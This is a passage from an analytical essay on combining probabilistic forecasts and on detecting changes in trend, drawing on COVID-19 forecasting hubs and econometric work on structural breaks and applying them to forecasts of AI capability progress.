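If most forecasters expect a value near 10 and the rest expect one near 20, taking the median at each quantile reproduces the majority's forecast and drops the minority's. Taking the mean at each quantile produces a narrow distribution around 13, a value none of them expects. The linear pool, which averages the forecasters' probabilities, keeps both views, with one peak near 10 and a smaller one near 20.

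Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, give the general formulas. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ, cumulative distribution Fᵢ and quantile function Qᵢ, then:

mean of the quantiles: Q(θ) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(θ)

linear pool: F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x)

Here F(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x, and Q(θ) is the quantile at probability θ. Both rules give the same mean, 13 in the example. But the variance of the linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means, or 1 + 21 = 22, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.7. Averaging the quantiles leaves the standard deviation at 1, the same as if the forecasters had agreed.

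The choice between quantile averaging and a linear pool depends on why the forecasts disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, explain that quantile averaging treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one true distribution, so their differences should cancel, as they would if five people measured the same table and got slightly different lengths. A linear pool treats the forecasts as alternative futures, any of which might happen. If three people expect a parcel on Monday and two expect it on Friday, averaging their answers would suggest Wednesday, when none of them expects it.

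The linear pool's intervals are often too wide. Howerton and colleagues report that if every forecaster is well calibrated, the pool is well calibrated only when all the forecasts are identical. If the forecasters are overconfident and disagree somewhat, the extra width can correct for this. In practice, simple linear pools of short-term disease forecasts tend to give intervals that are too wide, according to Shandross and colleagues. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident, a linear pool that left out the most extreme values did best.

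The interval score from the first section, where lower is better, shows how much the choice of aggregate matters in the example. If the outcome is 10, the 95% interval from the median of the quantiles scores 3.9 and the linear pool's scores 13.2. If the outcome is 20, the linear pool's interval still scores 13.2, but the interval from the median of the quantiles scores about 325. On this measure, the linear pool is the better choice if the minority is right more than about 3% of the time.

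The US Hub had a good reason to switch from the mean to the median in July 2020. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiments behind the Hub's methods. Teams sometimes submitted absurd forecasts because of software errors or odd data. Ensembles that used the mean repeatedly produced extreme forecasts in such cases, and the median usually scored better. In February 2021, for example, the data for Ohio contained a large spike in deaths that belonged to earlier weeks, and the teams' forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

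But Ray and colleagues found that the median ensembles' distributions were lower than the mean ensembles', which made calibration worse for cases, where the forecasts were already too low. They also warned against deleting outliers automatically, because one or two extreme-looking models had occasionally been the only ones to predict exponential growth correctly. In Poland, two models predicted the spring 2021 peak while the median ensemble predicted further growth (see the previous section). A linear pool would have kept some probability on a downturn there, but it would have helped much less when nearly all the teams underestimated the growth.

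The rule for combining forecasts matters at least as much for AI, where forecasters often seem to disagree about what kind of future to expect rather than about the exact value of a number. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that Samotsvety's members gave AI-driven transformation a relatively high chance, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its survey of existential risk were more sceptical. The median of two such groups' combined forecasts would mostly reflect which group was larger.

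A median can also react late. In the example, it stays at 10 as forecasters change their minds one by one, then jumps to 20 once more than half have switched. Real opinions are more spread out, so a real median would move more smoothly, but anyone who follows only the median could still miss a growing minority for some time. The median of a linear pool, 10.6 in the example, has much the same problem. Readers need the whole distribution to see the minority's forecast.

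### Weights learned before the change

Instead of counting every forecaster equally, an organiser can give more weight to those with good records. Ray and colleagues tested this with the formula:

weight of a model ∝ exp(−θ × its recent relative score)

If θ is 0, all models get equal weight, and a larger θ gives more weight to models with better recent scores. Suppose three models have relative scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, where lower is better. With θ = 5, their weights are about 79%, 18% and 4%. In the main test, the computer selected the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and, each week, the θ that would have worked best over that period.

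The method looked promising while Ray and colleagues were developing it, up to April 2021. They then settled the details and ran it on new data from May 2021 to March 2022, where it continued to beat the simple median for deaths but did worse for cases.

During the Delta wave, in July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. Because the weights depended on past results, they shifted towards this model just as its forecasts were getting worse. The same thing happened in January 2022, when a model from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory captured the start of the Omicron wave and then overshot near the peak.

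Ray and colleagues also calculated, with hindsight, the best weights for each week. These changed so much that one week's weights gave little guidance to the next week's. Limiting any single model to 20% or 30% of the total weight improved the case forecasts considerably, mostly near the peaks, although the researchers found this limit by looking back at the same data. Death forecasts were different because a few models had stable records, helped by case counts that predicted where deaths were going. For cases, the models with the best records were often just extending the recent trend, so giving them more weight made the ensemble overshoot the peaks by more.

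AI forecasting can have the same problem even without formal weights. People pay more attention to forecasters with good records, and during a long stretch of steady progress, those who expect it to continue build good records. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* illustrates this with a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

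The correct forecaster gains surprisingly little even after the disaster. Suppose it comes in the fiftieth year. The squared errors then add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%. A weighting scheme based on this score would barely distinguish the two, and in every earlier year it would have favoured the wrong one. The essay adds that people who succeed at short-term questions may have learned that things change more slowly than expected. That habit would make their forecasts worse if AI progress sped up.

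### Late, revised and private data

A forecast that starts from wrong data about the present will usually get the future wrong too. COVID-19 data had many such problems because states reported cases late, changed their definitions and later corrected their figures. Ray and colleagues point out that a team's score could change greatly depending on whether its forecasts were compared with the original or corrected figures.

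However, these corrections do not explain the failures during the waves. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks whose case counts had later changed, and the results were essentially the same. Leaving out weeks with suspicious figures, about 3% of the total, along with the week after each, also made little difference. These checks don't cover the ordinary delay between infection and a reported test, which affects every week. The teams forecast cases by the date of the report, so even accurate reports described infections from some time before.

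In AI, the closest equivalent is a model that a company has built but not released. Public measures include a model only after outsiders can test it, so they may lag behind what companies have internally. A later section examines the evidence for this lag.

If the delay before release is constant, the public trend has the correct slope, but any change in slope shows up late by the length of the delay. A changing delay is more confusing because it distorts the slope itself. Suppose the best model inside the companies improves by a steady two points a quarter, while the delay grows steadily from three months to six over a year. The public series would gain only 1.5 points a quarter, and progress would seem to have slowed. If companies later shortened the delay at the same rate, the public series would gain 2.5 points a quarter, and progress would seem to have sped up.

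This cause could matter more for AI than it did for COVID-19. Nobody had a complete count of current infections during the pandemic, but some people in AI already know the results that public forecasters are trying to predict. An aggregate that excludes those people could miss a change that has already happened, however well its organisers combine the remaining forecasts.

### Where the comparison with epidemics breaks down

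An epidemic wave has to end because infections use up the people who can still catch the disease. People also become more careful when hospitals fill up. If each case would infect three others in a population with no immunity, infections start to fall once more than two thirds of people are immune, even if nobody changes their behaviour. AI progress may slow when money, chips or electricity run short, but nothing comparable requires it to reverse.

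This difference makes AI easier to forecast in ordinary times. Many of the pandemic ensembles' errors came from extending growth past a peak. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports the same pattern in Australia, where the ensemble tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred. It also tended to underestimate the start of waves. An AI forecaster who extends a rising trend is much less likely to overshoot a peak.

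But the difference makes an acceleration more dangerous to miss. Epidemiologists knew that each wave would turn and had a theory of why, even if they couldn't say when, whereas AI forecasters have no established theory for predicting when the pace will change. A missed epidemic wave also ends within months, which limits the forecast's error. If AI progress moves to a faster trend and stays there, a forecast based on the old trend gets worse every month.

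AI forecasts can also be checked against far fewer outcomes. The US analysis of cases covered 27,489 combinations of week and place, while only a handful of AI models set new records each year. With so few results, overconfidence is hard to detect. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, there is still a 38% chance of at most one miss in ten independent forecasts, which would look acceptable. This puts AI aggregates at a disadvantage, because their organisers have little data for widening the intervals or choosing weights. The gap is smaller for abrupt changes, because all those weeks and places went through only a few national waves.

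Finally, forecasts can affect what they predict. A forecast of rising cases may persuade people to stay at home, so that fewer cases occur and the forecast looks too high. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* raises the same possibility for AI risks, where a high estimate may lead people to act and so prevent the feared outcome. A forecast of fast progress in AI capabilities could instead help bring that progress about, because investors who believe it may pay for the computing power that makes it happen.

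If AI companies treat a published trend as a target and adjust their spending to meet it, extrapolation will look more accurate. If signs of faster progress attract money that speeds up progress further, a small change of pace could grow into a large one. Forecasts that leave out this feedback would then be too low, and averaging them would not correct the error. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

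## What happens to an extrapolated trend when its slope changes?

Many forecasts of AI capability start from a line fitted to past results. If the slope of the true trend changes, they all miss in the same direction. Economists have studied this problem closely because their own models have often failed when economies changed abruptly.

### Which changes ruin a forecast

In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) assume that every forecasting model is wrong in some way and that the process it describes sometimes shifts without warning. They list the possible sources of forecast error, including random noise, imprecise estimates, faulty data, missing variables and changes in the process itself, and examine which of them make forecasts wrong on average. Most only make forecasts less precise, with errors in both directions.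 Large errors that keep the same sign come mainly from location shifts, which are changes in a series' average level or growth rate.

Suppose a café sells an average of 200 coffees a day, and five more for every degree colder than usual. If customers become twice as sensitive to the weather, the owner's forecasts will be too low on cold days and too high on warm ones, but still right on average. If an office opens next door and average sales rise to 260, the forecasts will be about 60 too low every day until the owner replaces the 200 with the new average.

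The model that fits the past best can forecast worst after a break. Clements and Hendry compare a carefully estimated economic model with a naive rule that the next change will equal the last one. The estimated model is more precise while conditions stay the same. After the average shifts, its forecasts keep returning to the old one, so it misses by the same amount each period. The naive rule misses the shift too, but its errors then shrink because the latest change already reflects the new conditions.

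### The error of a straight line

Suppose a series follows y = a + bt until time T, when its slope rises from b to b + d. After another h years:

actual value: a + b(T + h) + dh

old line: a + b(T + h)

error: dh

The starting level and the old slope cancel out. The error depends only on how much the slope changed and how long ago.

If an index that has gained 8 points a year starts gaining 15, the change in slope, d, is 7 points a year. The index will be 3.5 points above the old line after six months, 7 points above it after a year and 14 after two. A forecaster using the old line would expect a 30-point gain to take three years and nine months, but at the new rate it takes two years.

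For a series that grows exponentially, the same calculation applies to its logarithm. If a time horizon that doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth per year) starts doubling every four months (8-fold growth per year), an extrapolation of the old trend will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 5.9 after two.

Forecasters can keep using a trend's old slope for years after it has changed. For example, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK government's official forecaster, repeatedly expected UK productivity to grow faster than it did, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where researchers answer questions about the economy.

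Most analysts would refit the line as new data arrived, but this helps less than one might expect. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the series with time, divided by the variance of time. If the data cover L years with frequent, evenly spaced measurements, the variance of time is L²/12. The part of the series above the old line is zero before the break and grows by d a year afterwards, so h years after the break its covariance with time is d × (h²/4 − h³/(6L)). Dividing one by the other gives:

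fitted slope = b + d × (3p² − 2p³), where p = h/L

Here p is the share of the fitted period that comes after the break. With four years of data before the break and one year after, p is 0.2, and the fitted slope has moved only about 10% of the way from 8 to 15. The table shows how far a one-year-ahead forecast falls short, assuming no noise and four years of data before the break.

| Years since the break | Old line kept | Line refitted to all data | Line refitted to the last two years |
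|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 10.5 | 0 |

Refitting to all the data stops the error from growing without limit, but the error stays near 11 points for years. The fitted slope is too low, and the line passes below the newest points because a straight line can't follow a bend. Even after four years, when half the data come from after the change, the fitted slope is only 11.5.

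### Why the intervals become too narrow

The usual prediction interval for a straight line comes from this formula:

variance of the forecast error = σ² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here σ is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of measurements and t̄ is their average date. The 1 in the brackets stands for the scatter of the new measurement, and the other two terms stand for uncertainty about the line's level and slope. Those two terms shrink as data accumulate. The formula has no term for the chance that the slope will change, so a longer history makes the interval narrower even if the old slope no longer applies.

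Suppose the index scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the forecaster has enough data to ignore uncertainty about the line. The 95% interval then extends about 3.9 points either side of the forecast. If the slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the interval's true coverage falls to 58% after six months and 6% after a year.

Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the pace of frontier progress. Over three years, that implies a gain of 1.35 to 2.01 units. If the estimated pace of 0.55 units a year doubled immediately, the three-year gain would be 3.3 units, which is above that range. The interval covers only uncertainty about the past slope, not the possibility that the slope will change.

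### Ways to adapt, and what they cost

The two-year fit in the table recovers quickly because it soon drops the old data, but with real measurements, a slope estimated from a short window is much noisier. The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to one over the cube of the window's length, so halving the window makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large. For an index measured quarterly with a scatter of 2 points, the standard error is about 0.4 points a year with four years of data and 3.6 with one. An analyst who estimated a slope of 11 from one year of data could not rule out 8 or 15.

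Keeping some data from before a break can improve a forecast, even when the break's date is known. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that old data bias the forecast but reduce its variance. The best estimation window includes more old data when the break is small, when the data have become noisier since the break, and when there are few new observations, as is always the case just after a break. Forecasters rarely know a break's date or size, which makes the best window hard to find.

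Averaging forecasts fitted to different amounts of recent data can reduce the error that follows a change in slope. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) studies a series that rises by a fixed amount plus noise each period, until that amount changes. With 100 observations, ten of them after the change, a forecast based on all the data misestimates the new average gain by 90% of the change. Averaging the forecasts based on the most recent 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 100 observations reduces that to about 70%. Averaging lowers the mean squared error by 31% of the noise variance if the change is as large as the noise's standard deviation, and raises it by 0.8% if there was no change. When Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns in 20 stock markets, averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

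Forecasters can also correct the forecast directly through intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. This works well after a jump in level, because the gap between the old line and the data stays the same size, but after a slope change the gap keeps growing. In the example, an analyst who raises the old line by 7 points after a year will be 7 points too low again a year later, when the index is 14 points above the old line. Repeating the correction each year keeps the error at 7 points.

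Differencing means forecasting from changes rather than levels, and its simplest form is the naive rule that the next gain will equal the last. One year after the break, this rule correctly forecasts another gain of 15, but it also amplifies noise. The forecast equals twice the latest value minus the one before. If each measurement has an independent error with variance σ², the latest value contributes 4σ² to the variance of the forecast error, and the earlier value and the new measurement contribute σ² each, for a total of 6σ². With a scatter of 2 points, the typical error is 4.9 points even when the trend is steady. Clements and Hendry find that differencing only doubles the noise variance, because in their models each shock becomes a lasting part of the series.

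Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, tested seven methods on 1,000 simulated series in which the average of one variable began to shift at a set date. The first shift was four times the noise's standard deviation. When it arrived, every method that did not assume knowledge of the break missed it by the full amount. Afterwards, the typical error was about 1.5 with intercept correction and 4.1 without any adjustment. When the shift was smaller than the noise, intercept correction did worse than no adjustment. In a related test, the forecaster knew the date and shape of the break and had to estimate only its size and speed. This gave little advantage over the simple corrections, because a few observations were not enough to estimate the size and speed precisely.

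In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) add a new trend to the model after one or two large errors and estimate it from those few observations. In simulations comparing five methods, this gave the best forecasts after one new observation when the change in slope was at least twice the noise's standard deviation, and after two when the change was smaller. When there had been no break, adding a trend made the forecasts slightly worse.

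The three economists then applied the method to UK consumer prices from 2021 to 2024. The trend shifted four times, and each time the next month's forecast missed badly. After the third shift, in April 2022, the revised model forecast prices up to September 2023 with a typical error of 0.47%, and captured the peak in annual inflation and most of the fall that followed. It then missed the fourth shift. The exercise was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than forecasts published at the time. *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, by the same economists, reports that two or three periods were also enough in simulations and in a model of UK money demand after a 1984 change in the law.

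Two or three new observations would help someone forecasting AI capabilities much less than someone forecasting UK prices. UK prices are published every month and scattered around their fitted trend by only about 0.2%. Record-setting AI models appear much less often, and the 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three doublings, so a slope estimated from one or two such results would be very uncertain.

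Another option is to let the slope drift:

this year's slope = last year's slope + u, where u is a random change with standard deviation τ

Each new result then moves the estimated slope a little, and the intervals widen quickly with the horizon. If τ is 3 points a year, uncertainty about the slope alone contributes a standard deviation of 3 points to a one-year forecast and 11 points to a three-year one. This is more realistic than a fixed slope, but it suits gradual change better than abrupt change. If u is normally distributed with that τ, the chance that the slope rises by 7 points or more within a year is only 1%. Raising that chance to 10% requires a τ of about 5.5, which makes the 95% interval for a one-year forecast extend at least 11 points either side, even in ordinary years.

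### Predicting the break itself

All of these methods adjust only after a break has affected the data. Clements and Hendry say that differencing tracks outcomes after the event and doesn't really forecast them. A forecaster needs information that the series doesn't contain to predict a change.

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry set out six conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have it in time. The model must use that information, the forecaster needs a workable way to choose the right model, and the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful. Their example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Scientists had no usable information to predict the earthquake that caused it. After the earthquake, instruments could have warned the coasts before the wave arrived, but the Indian Ocean did not have them yet.

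Castle and colleagues also distinguish the "normal forces" that move a series from the "break drivers" that shift it. UK demand for money normally depended on prices, incomes and interest rates. In 1984 a new law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and demand shifted relative to all three. A forecaster who followed only the usual economic data would have missed the cause. Reading the bill might have led them to expect some change, but its size would still have been hard to predict. Castle and colleagues admit they have no clear economic example of anyone forecasting a break before it happened.

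### Giving a break a probability

A forecaster who can't predict a break can still allow for one. Suppose an index gains 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points around the forecast, and there is a 25% chance that the pace is about to double. The forecast for next year's gain is then a mixture of two bell curves:

forecast = 0.75 × Normal(15, 2) + 0.25 × Normal(30, 2)

The second number in each bracket is the standard deviation. The first curve holds 75% of the total probability and the second holds 25%. The median is the value with half the total probability below it. Almost none of the second curve lies that low, so the median is the point with two thirds of the first curve below it, which is 15.9. The 90th percentile has the whole first curve below it, plus another 15% of the total probability from the second. That 15% is 60% of the second curve, which puts the 90th percentile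 at 30.5. The table shows the effect of different probabilities.

| Chance that the pace doubles at once | Median gain | 90th percentile | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 17.6 | 18.9 |
| 5% | 15.1 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| 10% | 15.3 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| 25% | 15.9 | 30.5 | 32.6 |

The median barely moves, and even the 90th percentile hardly changes if the chance of a doubling is 5%. If the doubling were equally likely to come at any point in the year, a 25% chance would raise the 90th percentile only to about 24, because the faster pace would usually apply for only part of the year.

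Over longer horizons the median moves as well. Suppose there is a 25% chance at the start of each year that the pace doubles, if it hasn't already. After three years there is a 58% chance that it has doubled, and the median total gain is about 60 points, compared with 45 on the old trend. A forecaster who thinks such a break is fairly likely each year should not use the old trend as the central forecast for three years ahead.

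The probability of a break in the trend is hard to choose, but past breaks are one source for estimating it. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) uses history to estimate distributions for the size of breaks and the time between them, then averages its forecasts over the breaks that might still come. This method predicted US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons.

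AI has a much shorter record. Suppose an analyst counts one sharp acceleration in six years and starts with no view about how common they are. A standard rule adds one to the number of accelerations and two to the number of years, which gives 2/8, or 25% a year. But the 90% range runs from about 5% to 52%. The estimate also covers any acceleration the analyst counted, and a doubling of the pace would be rarer. Data from elsewhere can help. For example, economists forecast how people in Britain would respond to new interest-bearing accounts by using an estimate of how Americans had responded. It is less clear which other technologies resemble AI closely enough for this kind of comparison.

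A second source is reasoning about causes. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should expect many sudden jumps, such as the gain in mathematics when models began to use more computing power while answering. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but thinks it fails badly for tasks AI can't yet do, which have no trend to extend.

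Erdil's estimate concerns human-level AI rather than a faster trend, but it shows how a forecaster can derive a probability without any past breaks to draw on. Erdil models the development of algorithms that match the brain's as a search requiring an unknown amount of computation. The lower limit is the amount people have already used, up to 10³⁰ operations, and the upper limit is 10⁴⁵, a physical bound on the useful computation evolution could have done. Erdil assumes that the required amount is equally likely to fall within any tenfold step between these limits. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen steps, which gives it a 20% chance of succeeding by then. Erdil halves this to allow for the model being wrong, then argues that the real figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing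 power.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the limit were 10³⁵, the same growth would give 60%. Most of the support for a number like this comes from its assumptions, so forecasters who publish one should show how it changes under different assumptions.

Forecasters can also average a group's probabilities in a linear pool. Any such estimate will take a long time to check against outcomes. If the true chance of a break were 25% a year, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing none in five years.

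## How soon can a change in trend be detected after it begins?

A forecaster who fails to predict a change can still limit the damage by noticing it early. Statisticians have several tests for this, all of which compare how well an unchanged trend and a trend that bends fit the data. With any of these tests, the analyst must either wait longer or accept more false alarms.

### Looking back for a break

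The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960. It applies when the analyst already has a date in mind, such as the launch of a new kind of AI model. The analyst fits one straight line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if nothing has changed, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

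F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared distances between the points and the single line, and S₂ is the same sum for the two separate lines. There are n measurements, and each line has k = 2 parameters (a level and a slope). Suppose 24 quarterly measurements give S₁ = 120 and S₂ = 80. Then F = (40/2) / (80/20) = 5. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 3.49 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would normally conclude that the trend had changed.

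That 5% applies only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who tries many dates and reports the best one is more likely to report a false positive. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out a correction for searching for the break date. The analyst calculates F at every candidate date and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. For a model with two parameters and plenty of data, F must exceed 3.0 at a date chosen in advance, but about 5.9 if the analyst has searched the middle 70% of the series. The 5.9 figure comes from a table for data without a time trend, so for a trend line the analyst would need to simulate the right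 value. An F of 5 would be good evidence of a break at a date chosen in advance, but probably not at one found by searching.

The search doesn't test for breaks in the first and last 15% of the data because a line through only a few points can have almost any slope. With five years of data, this excludes the latest nine months. A break in those months can still raise F at earlier dates, so the analyst might notice a change but would date it too early.

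Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks in 1998. Their method fits a line to every possible stretch of consecutive measurements (at most 300 in a series of 24), then uses these fits to find the best way to divide the series into two segments, three segments and so on. The analyst tests whether one break fits significantly better than none, then whether two fit better than one, and stops when another break improves the fit too little. Each segment must have a minimum length, so this method is also better for studying the past than for detecting a break that has just happened.

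### Watching for a break as results arrive

All of these tests examine a finished series once. An analyst who reruns a test at the 5% level every quarter for five years runs it 20 times. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Methods designed for continuous monitoring account for this repetition.

One of the oldest is the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It can detect a series of small errors in the same direction, none of which would look unusual alone. Each quarter, the analyst updates a running total:

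new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

Here z is the latest forecast error, in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary noise from building up, and the total never falls below zero. The analyst raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 4.

The table below applies this to the invented index from the first section, which gains 2 points a quarter up to quarter 3 and 4 points a quarter afterwards. The measurements now include noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

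| Quarter | Old trend | Measured value | Error in standard deviations | CUSUM total | Probability that the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 103.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 104 | 101.8 | −1.1 | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 106 | 108.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 4 | 108 | 108.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7% |
| 5 | 110 | 114.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 56% |
| 6 | 112 | 117.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 96% |

The total passes 4 in quarter 6, nine months after the faster pace began. The change didn't show in quarter 4 because noise cancelled most of the extra gain. The result for quarter 3 looked more like a change in trend, even though the pace hadn't yet increased.

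The last column comes from a simple version of Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007. The method keeps a probability for every possible date of the most recent break. Before each new result, it moves a small share of the probability to the possibility that a break is just starting. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the new result would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. In this version, the only possible break is a single doubling of the pace, which has a 5% chance of happening each quarter. The full method allows repeated breaks and must also estimate the new trend, which takes more data.

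By quarter 6 the method assigns a probability of almost 100% to the pace having doubled, but only 54% to the correct starting quarter. An analyst who expects breaks to be rarer will recognise one later. If the assumed chance of a break were 1% a quarter instead of 5%, the probability that the pace had doubled would be 19% in quarter 5 and 80% in quarter 6.

The analyst chooses the CUSUM's threshold to balance detection speed against false alarms. The next table shows the effect of that choice when the pace doubles from two points a quarter to four. The delays assume that measurements after the break fall exactly on the new trend, and the false-alarm figures come from a standard approximation.

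| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Delay if the noise is 2 points | Delay if the noise is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 10 years | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 85 years | 9 months | 15 months |
| 6 | 640 years | 12 months | 18 months |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 makes false alarms almost nine times rarer and adds only three months to the delay. Doubling the noise affects the delay more, adding six months at either threshold. A speed-up from two points a quarter to three would take as long to detect as a speed-up from two to four with twice the noise.

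These false-alarm rates are too low for AI because they hold only if the analyst knows the old trend exactly. With just a few years of data, the estimated slope will be slightly wrong, and forecast errors will grow every quarter, as they would after a real break.

### A simulated doubling of AI progress

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly an acceleration could be detected from benchmark scores. In the simulations, AI capability rises by about 0.55 units a year until a known date and then speeds up, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Only scores between 5% and 95% count.

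Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities with their usual method. They then fitted a line with one bend to the most capable models, using software to find the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a certain multiple of the slope before it.

With a normal amount of noise, and with every model following the faster trend, the researchers detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. As in the CUSUM example, noise had the largest effect on the delay. Increasing it from half the normal level to four times that level made the delay 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. To the researchers' surprise, it made little difference whether the pace doubled, quadrupled or rose eightfold.

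The short delay depends partly on plentiful data. At 600 models in ten years, 10 to 15 appear every two or three months, although only some are at the frontier. The simulation also makes each model's scores available immediately, so the delay doesn't include the time real evaluators need.

The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration. After an alarm, the probability is:

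0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.38) = 47%

It would be 70% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 38% at the highest. Such an alarm is a reason to investigate, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the trend has changed.

The detection rule probably explains part of the problem. It compares two estimated slopes without accounting for their uncertainty, and a slope based on the few models after a bend can be high by chance. Unlike Andrews's test, it also doesn't use a stricter threshold to correct for searching over dates. Ho and colleagues call their rule ad hoc and suggest that established methods for sequential testing might do better. Requiring a second alarm from an independent measure would also help. If each measure had a 38% chance of a false alarm, the chance that both would raise one is only about 14%. The capability index and the time horizon are too closely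 related to give the full benefit.

Ho and colleagues then applied the method to real models. The best-fitting bend was in about April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just below their twofold threshold, so it did not count as a detection. But the shortfall is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the slopes, so the result is not evidence of steady progress. METR's time horizon showed a possible speed-up of about 1.75 times in the same year, which gives some support to the finding of an acceleration.

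Ho and colleagues used data that ran well into 2025, which included more than a year of results after the trend changed. Their historical result therefore does not show how quickly anyone could have noticed the change at the time.

### Comparing famous months with ordinary ones

A search for a break always returns a date, and people can usually think of an event that happened around then. One safeguard is a placebo test, in which the analyst repeats the calculation for dates when nothing special happened. If a break at those dates fits the data equally well, the apparent break at the date of the event is weak evidence of a real change.

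In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) used this approach to look for a break around well-known AI events in 2022. Their data were monthly counts of US patent documents in eight areas of AI and Google searches for 20 AI-related terms, rather than measures of AI capability. They modelled how the two series moved together. For each month of 2022, they took the surrounding two years and compared a single model for the whole period with separate models for the first and second halves, much as in a Chow test. Four of the months contained a milestone, such as the release of ChatGPT or the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the other eight served as placebos.

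The strongest apparent break was in February, a placebo month. Eight of the twelve months were placebos, so one of them would rank first two thirds of the time by chance, and a milestone month in first place would also have been weak evidence. The low rank of ChatGPT's release month, eleventh out of twelve, is more surprising.

Even so, the result does not rule out an effect from ChatGPT. US patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing, so most inventions inspired by ChatGPT would have appeared after the data ended in December 2023. Rafe and Das also found that one measure of the size of the shift, rather than the improvement in fit, peaked around ChatGPT's release. They treat the analysis as exploratory and note that ten years of monthly US data give it limited statistical power.

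The same check would be useful for claims about AI capability. An analyst who finds a change in trend near the release of a famous model should report how many other months would have shown a change of similar size.

### Why detection takes longer in practice

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, an updated set of tasks and estimates released in January 2026, covers 14 models, 11 of which counted as state of the art (METR, 2026). The earliest of those 11 was a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and the latest was Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so a new record came only about once every three months.

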